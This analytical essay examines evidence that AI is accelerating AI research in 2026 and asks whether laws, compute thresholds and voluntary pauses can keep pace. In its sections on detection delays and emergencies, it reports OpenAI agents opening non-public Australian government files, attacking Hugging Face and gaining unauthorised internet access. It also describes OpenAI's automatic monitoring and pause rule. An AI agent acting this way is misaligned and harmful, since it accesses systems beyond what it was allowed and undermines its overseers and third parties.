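List prices also mix the amount of work with the price of each unit. OpenAI's other measure avoids this by counting agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of continuous running. Before June, all the agents together ran for less time than the research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. In November OpenAI instead counted agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day. The Argentine news site Infobae (2026) reports that use on this measure reached 5.7 in October, equivalent to nearly two agents per researcher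 running day and night. This was 11 times the level in May, which is also a doubling about every six weeks.

A third measure is tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces. In a separate study of its staff, OpenAI found that the median researcher's token output rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, doubling about every five weeks. All three measures show use of agents doubling every four to six weeks, though they cover different months.

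### Why research output can grow more slowly

An input that starts near zero can double many times before it makes much difference to the total. Suppose a laboratory spends $10,000 a day on each researcher's salary and experiments, plus $14 on agents. If spending on agents rises to $2,400 a day per researcher, it has grown about 170-fold, but the laboratory's total spending on research has grown by about 24%.

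Growth like this cannot continue for long. After another 12 monthly doublings, the median researcher would be using almost $10 million worth of agents a day, and thirty such researchers would use more than $100 billion worth a year. Cheaper computing would delay this, but at the rates of improvement described earlier it could not offset monthly doubling.

More agent time also doesn't produce proportionately more research. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it could never have matched a 170-fold increase. Success also varied widely between tasks. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, 35% of attempts to launch one and 25% of attempts to write code for the systems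 that run finished models.

As agents take over the easier tasks, the remaining ones take up more of researchers' time and limit overall progress. OpenAI gave this as a reason to expect slower progress than its measures of agent use suggest, and added that computing power for experiments could become a tighter limit. In August, OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since January 2025, but its researchers also had much more computing power.

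OpenAI's staff were also asked, hypothetically, what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team that loses 40% of its members can maintain its output if agents make the remaining members about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large gain for one tool, though much smaller than the growth in agent use.

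### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI systems can do is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

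METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, puts the doubling time for newer models at about three and a half months, and METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 89 days for models released since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are a little longer. In May, the UK AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months. Horizons would have to grow three or four times as fast to double every month.

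The newest values are too uncertain to show whether that is starting to happen. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would take 15 months to grow from the lower figure to the higher. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures on long tasks to determine where its success rate drops. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. It considers any higher value unreliable with its current tasks.

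Whether a model is above the trend can also depend on the success rate used. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on or slightly below it at 80%. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar for work that has to be reliable.

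Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score every task and that none involves working with other agents. He also thinks the people whose times METR used were too few and too similar. If these problems distort the results for old and new models equally, they affect the length of the horizons more than their growth. They would exaggerate growth if developers had mainly improved their models at tasks a computer can score.

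### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of task and has no ceiling at 16 hours. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this training have improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026).

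These rates can be converted into doubling times for effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues report a gain of 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The conversion assumes that better algorithms raise the score just as more compute does.

| Points per year | Where the rate comes from | Doubling time of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | models without reasoning | 9 months |
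| 14 | best models since September 2024 | about 4 months |
| 16.4 | OpenAI's internal index since August 2025 | 3.3 months |
| 54 | needed for monthly doubling | 1 month |
| 234 | needed for weekly doubling | 1 week |

Epoch AI estimates that growth in the index accelerated once, by about 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% that October. AI agents probably did not cause either acceleration, because the median OpenAI researcher still hardly used them in February 2026. The rise of reasoning models around the same time as the accelerations is a better explanation.

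In a broader comparison, Epoch AI found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best fitted three measures of ability. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Several curves that keep getting steeper also fitted individual measures well. The public data are therefore compatible with a single step up in 2024 followed by steady growth, but they don't rule out a gradual acceleration.

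### Anthropic's measures of AI-led research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The share doubled about every five or six weeks, but it can't double twice more, because that would take it past 100%. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

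The AI-led share rose more than 26-fold, but this doesn't show that research has become faster, since Claude could lead a project that takes just as long as before. In its August risk report, summarised by Benzinga (2026), Anthropic judged that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. It was less confident of this than before, because its models were starting to reach the top scores on its tests.

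In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents must still have more than doubled each researcher's output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Kwa (2026) notes that other METR staff disagree with the analysis.

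All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and a company in that position benefits from appearing to improve quickly. But Anthropic let outsiders examine the evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A small METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a different result from the August risk report. The scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure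 were 1.3 or 3.

If the earlier rate was close to 14 ECI points a year, a rate 1.9 times as fast means effective compute doubles about every two months. No other measure of research output has come as close to monthly doubling.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but considered this number uncertain and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI helped mostly by assisting people. It could not yet make major contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

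Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The part that remains public depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. The result also depends partly on three models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept growing at its old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

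Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects in informal polls. Users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company as much.

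### How much more research a faster pace requires

The two numbers can be consistent. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how a twelvefold gain for individuals might only double the company's progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to account for the entire acceleration in effective compute, so they must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

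Cotra also assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally and that σ, which measures how well one can replace the other, is 1. The pace of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so AI has to multiply the researchers' labour by 4 to 9 to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises her estimate of this multiplier for October 2026 to roughly 10.

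On the earlier figures, algorithms would have to improve about 6 times as fast for monthly doubling and 31 times as fast for weekly doubling. By the same square-root rule, AI would have to multiply research labour by 36 for monthly doubling and by about 960 for weekly doubling, even if ideas got no harder to find. If labour substitutes for compute less well than Cotra assumes, even unlimited labour might not be enough.

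Cotra still considers rapid acceleration a reasonable expectation. A simple extrapolation of the feedback from better models to faster research leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

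### Whether acceleration has begun

Before METR's study, leaders of both companies believed that AI had begun to speed up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of its dangers that same month (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI wrote at the time that its agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

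The author and technologist Ramez Naam took the opposite view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also from September. He argued that AI had reached a higher level without improving faster. He developed the case in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google had given to AI. He calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for faulty or ambiguous requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted.

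Naam's data describe real research work, which METR's tasks do not. But researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI reports that its researchers have been giving agents longer and more ambitious tasks. If people give better models harder tasks, the success rate can stay flat even as the models improve. The 80% threshold also makes a large difference, since OpenAI's agents succeed almost half the time on tasks of two to four hours, many times longer than 16 minutes.

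Naam accepts that Anthropic's models have improved faster, but attributes much of this to the company catching up with its rivals. That would explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included the rivals' models. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not determine how much AI contributed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but laboratories also spend money on other things.

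A year of faster growth at one company is therefore fairly well supported, although its size and cause depend on evidence that the public can't see. The evidence for faster growth across all companies' leading models is much weaker, because Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year and OpenAI's of 16.4 differ by less than a fifth and come from different versions of the index.

### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

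All these comparisons assume a scale on which equal steps represent equal progress. In 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten observed on the Princeton CITP blog that chess programs' Elo ratings had risen in an almost straight line for more than thirty years, although computing capacity and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially.

Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence made it only linearly better at designing others. The growth of intelligence *I* would then be proportional to its logarithm:

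dI/dt = *k* ln *I*

After time *T*, intelligence is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, which rises barely faster than a straight line. When intelligence grows from 10 to a million, its logarithm rises only from 2.3 to 13.8, so intelligence gains six times as many units a year, but each doubling takes more than ten thousand times as long. Felten could not prove that machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible and thought it undermined Good's argument.

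As in chess, multiplying compute by a constant factor adds a constant number of points on the ECI. The same models' progress is linear on the ECI but exponential on METR's scale, just as a linear rise in Elo rating corresponds to an exponential rise in the odds of winning. By a rule of thumb that Naam cites, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to the direct estimates.

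Felten's equation depends on the scale in the same way, because it needs a unit of intelligence. The feedback can be measured without such a unit, by how much faster or cheaper research becomes with a better model. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, estimate about 9% more research productivity per ECI point. If that percentage stayed constant, a gain of 14 points a year would more than triple productivity every year while the index rose in a straight line. Felten's objection would hold if the percentage shrank quickly enough as models improved.

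METR tried a more direct measurement in July 2026, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed took about $2,500 of human work, a figure it considers very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, whereas $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster. Agents were better value than people only on small budgets, up to $3,300 for the best agent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since then.

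## Whether laws and institutions could keep up

How far laws and regulators would fall behind depends on how many doublings fit into the time they need to respond.

### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law on AI so far. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

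| Stage of the AI Act | Ended | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From proposal to political agreement | December 2023 | 32 |
| From agreement to entry into force | August 2024 | 8 |
| From entry into force to enforcement powers | August 2026 | 24 |

The AI computing capacity sold each quarter currently doubles every nine months. At that pace, it would double about seven times in those 64 months, compared with 64 times if it doubled every month and about 276 times if it doubled every week. The most generous physical limit calculated earlier, which assumes chips at Landauer's limit running on all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, allows only 46 doublings. Computing power that doubled every month would have reached that limit more than a year before the Commission could enforce the rules.

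The technology changed a good deal during the legislative process, even at its actual pace. The Commission's draft contained no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and negotiators had to add such rules.

The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026 and August 2027. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The last of them will apply more than seven years after the Act was proposed, long enough for nearly ten doublings at nine months each.

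A single American state can move faster. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, began as a bill in January 2025. The governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. A year is quick for a law of this kind, and computing power that doubles every nine months would double little more than once in that time. But the same senator had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it. Counting from that first attempt, California took 23 months, or two and a half doublings.

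### Thresholds counted in operations

The EU and California AI laws both use training compute to decide which models face the strictest rules. In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. California's threshold is 10^26.

Training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. The same increase would take a little over three months if compute doubled every month, and 23 days if it doubled every week.

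When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models were above it. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30, though far fewer had passed 10^26, among them xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but it never covered any of these models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, four weeks before xAI released Grok 3.

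*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. A regulator that had planned to examine a handful of models could then have more than a hundred. The paper also tests a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far, covering every model within a factor of ten of it. This threshold would cover about 15 new models a year throughout the period without legislators having to amend the law.

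A moving threshold does not solve the other problem, which is better software. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, abilities that once took 10^26 operations take 10^25 about two years later. If efficiency doubled every month, that would happen in a little over three months, and a company could train a model far beyond anything the legislators had in mind without exceeding the threshold. Monthly or weekly doubling is most plausible through better software on a fixed supply of chips, which is the scenario people fear most and the one in which a threshold in operations works worst.

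Legislators foresaw some of this. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and it can change the threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states then have at least three months to object. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions once a year.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed thresholds based on perplexity, which the company calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, what it would be with ten equally likely options. Better software lowers perplexity just as more compute does, so a company could not avoid such a threshold by becoming more efficient. But the number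 depends on which text the model has to predict and how the developer divides it into pieces, and it misses much of what a model learns in later stages of training. Regulators would have to specify the test themselves before they could compare companies.

### The delay in noticing

Institutions cannot respond to an event until they learn of it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. The Australian government learned of this 12 weeks later, on 10 September. In that time, computing power would grow by about a quarter if it doubled every nine months, nearly sevenfold if it doubled every month, and 4,096-fold if it doubled every week.

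*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also mentions a flaw in widely used software. The maintainers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was dangerous, and did not release a new version at the time. OpenAI found the danger in the autumn, so users went without the correction for more than half a year.

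California's law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Even if computing power doubled every week, it would double only about twice in 15 days. However, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline doesn't limit how long an incident can go undetected.

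Detecting acceleration also takes time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks and still left wide uncertainty. If effective compute had been doubling every week, it would have grown about 2,000-fold during the assessment.

### The case that institutions would be outrun

Solomonoff explained "future shock" by listing what the previous hundred years had brought: relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear power, the hydrogen bomb, lasers and large computers. He wrote that any one of these might take a person years to understand, and that a scientific community a hundred times as large could present them all in a single year.

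That comparison assumes that a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries a hundred times as fast. If progress rises only with the square root of research labour, the rule Cotra uses for algorithms, they would still produce ten years' worth of inventions each year. Solomonoff also pointed out that having decades to decide how to use nuclear energy had not guaranteed good decisions. In his view, both the weapons and the American power stations had cost enormous sums for little benefit.

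*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, illustrates a tenfold acceleration by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The first people walk on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide in 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

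A speed-up causes trouble when some things keep their old speed, such as human thought, learning and the schedules of parliaments. If everything sped up equally, including people, nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the problem to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. By the same reckoning, if computing power went from doubling every nine months to doubling every month, it would be like being awake for less than two hours a day. If it doubled every week, it would be like being awake for about 25 minutes a day.

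In their model, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort, by people and AI together, to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, doubling roughly every 13 months. They raise the requirement about tenfold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which shortens the doubling time to under ten months. Both rates are much slower than doubling every month, so laws could fall badly behind even if the month-then-week claim is wrong.

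Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, called the law's failure to keep up with technology the pacing problem in a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He attributed it to legislators writing most laws as if technology stood still, and to legislatures, regulators and courts becoming slower. David Collingridge had described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time they do, so much depends on it that it is hard to change. The faster a technology grows, the less time there is to learn about its effects before people depend on it.

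Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), identified four problems that new technology can create for law. The technology may need rules that do not exist, it may be unclear how existing rules apply, those rules may cover too much or too little, and some may become obsolete. The compute thresholds already show the third problem, since they catch a growing number of ordinary models and could miss a capable one trained efficiently.

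Much of the law applies to a new invention from the first day, without needing an update. A company that carelessly causes harm can be liable for it whether it used a steam engine or an AI agent. Amodei writes, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. However, a court may take years to reach a judgment, and compensation is of little use after a catastrophe.

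### Slow adoption and fast emergencies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society will have much more time to adapt than progress in the laboratory suggests. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them are separate processes, and the last is usually the slowest. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Faster doubling of a developer's computing power would not shorten the two years a hospital might take to approve a new system.

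This is a good reason to think that schools, labour law and most professions will have years to adapt. But AI can also harm people and institutions that haven't adopted it. The Australian government had not bought the agent that opened its files, and the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI. AI companies also adopt their own products faster than anyone else does. At OpenAI, a researcher's typical use of agents grew about 170-fold in seven months.

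Institutions can also act much faster in an emergency than in normal times. In March 1933, the United States Congress passed an emergency banking law on the day it received the bill. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the aircraft within three days. They already had the power to ground it after the first crash, which killed 189 people, but they let it fly for more than four months because they were not yet convinced that they should ground it.

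The 2020 pandemic is a closer comparison, because infections were doubling within days. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March, and it became law six days later, partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. Measuring the spread was a weak point. On 16 March, the government's scientific advisers thought that cases were doubling every five or six days. A week later, they put the doubling time for patients in intensive care at three to four days, and the country went into lockdown that evening. In 2025, the official inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 of England's first-wave deaths, nearly half the total.

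A government can pass a law in less than a week, but even that delay may do great harm. The British public could also see the danger in Italian hospitals before it reached their own. But if algorithmic efficiency doubles inside a company, outsiders may have no sign of it until the company releases a model or something goes wrong.

### AI advisers, automatic rules and control of chips

AI might speed up institutions as well as technology. Solomonoff hoped that intelligent machines would explain each new invention in terms people could follow, and he thought people would be foolish to use any invention the machines could not explain. He also expected the machines to predict the effects of a policy before anyone tried it. But he noted that publishing a prediction can change what people do and so make it false, and that someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the data or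 the question.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building such tools now and removing the rules that make it hard for governments to use them. They still expect human brains and official schedules to limit good decision-making. With the AI Act, for example, governments and members of parliament who disagreed about what they wanted spent 32 months negotiating. Checking, translating and formally approving the agreed text took another eight months, and AI could do a lot of that work. Companies and regulators then had two years to prepare before enforcement, which AI could also shorten. If AI had cut the eight months to one and the two years to one year, the Act would still have taken 45 months.

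Legislators can avoid some of this delay by agreeing in advance what will happen when a measurement reaches a certain value. American stock exchanges automatically stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. They did so four times in March 2020.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule of this type that OpenAI applies to its own research. Automatic monitors track what its most capable models do with tools, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. An hour is short even compared with a doubling time of one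 week, but OpenAI wrote and operates the rule and can change it.

Governments have more direct power over chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply chips, chips can be counted, and a few companies dominate the supply. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns, so a single government can do much to limit the supply of advanced chips by refusing an export licence. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Amodei supports three further bills on chip controls.

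These controls affect the supply of chips, which already grows slowly. They have much less effect on software running on chips that companies already own. To slow progress there, a government would have to limit how companies use their machines, and it would need people inside the companies to check whether they complied.

### The attempts of 2026 to slow AI down

In 2026, some of the companies began to slow down voluntarily. In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood in August to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also called for a slower pace. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*,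 and within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October, so for three weeks the public did not know that the pause was over. The company later wrote that the pause had come at "a real competitive cost", and that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to similar standards.

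Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and the world would lose its benefits. But he thinks companies have to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved, and that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work.

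Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The faster rivals are moving, the further behind anyone who pauses will fall. The table shows how much a rival's effective compute would grow during a pause. The four-month doubling time is roughly the current rate for the best models.

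| Length of pause | Doubling every 4 months | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September) | 6% | 28% | 3 times |
| 14 days (Anthropic's waiting period) | 8% | 38% | 4 times |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic's next model) | 27% | 2.6 times | 64 times |
| 90 days (Amodei's proposed law) | 67% | 8 times | 7,400 times |

At today's pace, a company can pause for six weeks and remain competitive. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although one day's trading is poor evidence. With weekly doubling, a company that stopped alone for six weeks would fall too far behind to catch up, so companies would find it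 hardest to pause voluntarily when a pause mattered most. If all the companies stopped together, the same doubling rate could be used to calculate how much growth they had prevented.

A waiting period also limits how fast effective compute can double, because each model has to wait before it can help build the next. If every generation waits 90 days and all progress comes from using the newest model, monthly doubling would require each generation to be about eight times as good as the last, and weekly doubling would require it to be thousands of times as good. With a 14-day wait, monthly doubling would require a gain of only 38% per generation, which new models might well provide. The proposed law's 90-day wait could therefore probably rule out monthly doubling, but Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is too short to do so. Both limits are weaker in practice because older models can continue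 the research while the new one waits.

There was no such law in early December. In September, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said the United States would not put on the brakes. That month he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Amodei notes supports outside evaluators like those Anthropic has let in. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. A hotline could shorten the delay in noticing, but it would not slow the growth of computing power.

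Amodei's five principles for legislation are risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, the waiting period, and capability thresholds that a company may not pass without better safeguards. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals got a cool reception outside Anthropic. Some critics thought them too weak. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that audits and risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to evade them, and he thinks the evaluators have not received the full access they were promised.

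Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The politics may change, since Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, writes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. One dispute is whether a federal law should stop states from passing their own. Amodei argues that it should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, which would also be quicker, judging by how fast California has moved. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a special committee of both chambers so that Congress can act in time.

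Competition makes it harder for laws and institutions to keep up. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's progress, according to Constantin.

### What would still work

| Response | Time it takes | Doublings at one a month | Doublings at one a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| New EU law | 64 months | 64 | 276 |
| New state law | 12 months | 12 | 51 |
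| Change to the EU's compute threshold | at least 3 months | 3 | 13 |
| Incident report in California | 15 days | 0.5 | 2 |
| Emergency law | 6 days | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI's alert rule | 1 hour | almost none | almost none |

Monthly doubling would be too fast for ordinary legislation, but some government measures could keep up. A parliament with a draft ready could pass an emergency law before the next doubling. Regulators could use powers they already had, as the aviation authorities did. A compute threshold that moved with the largest training run would stay up to date, as long as the growth came from hardware. California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of their internal models about every three months. Effective compute would grow eightfold between reports, but they could still be useful if they covered what the company plans to do next.

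Monthly doublings in software might also continue long enough for slower responses to matter. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 after AI takes over the research, or between 20 and 53 doublings. At one a month, these would take between 20 months and four and a half years. If legislators began at the start, a state law that took a year would arrive before the doublings ended, but one that took as long as the AI Act would arrive after.

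At one doubling a week, the same improvement takes between five months and a year. No ordinary law would come into force in time, and even an emergency law would arrive almost a week late, when computing power had nearly doubled again. Incident reports would describe systems that their developers had already replaced. By the time an inspector had studied a model for a week, the company would have one twice as good. Only automatic responses, such as monitors that pause a model within the hour, would keep up, and only if someone had built and tested them beforehand.

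Governments would not have to keep up with weekly doubling if they had already forbidden it. If a rule required people to examine each new model before it could do research on the next, the examination would take longer than a week, so companies could not sustain that pace without breaking the rule. Enforcement is easier because few companies have enough chips to matter and their data centres are visible from space. Checking what software runs inside them requires evaluators on the premises with the power to stop the work. In early December 2026, evaluators were at Anthropic by invitation, and the company was free to end its experimental 14-day waiting period.
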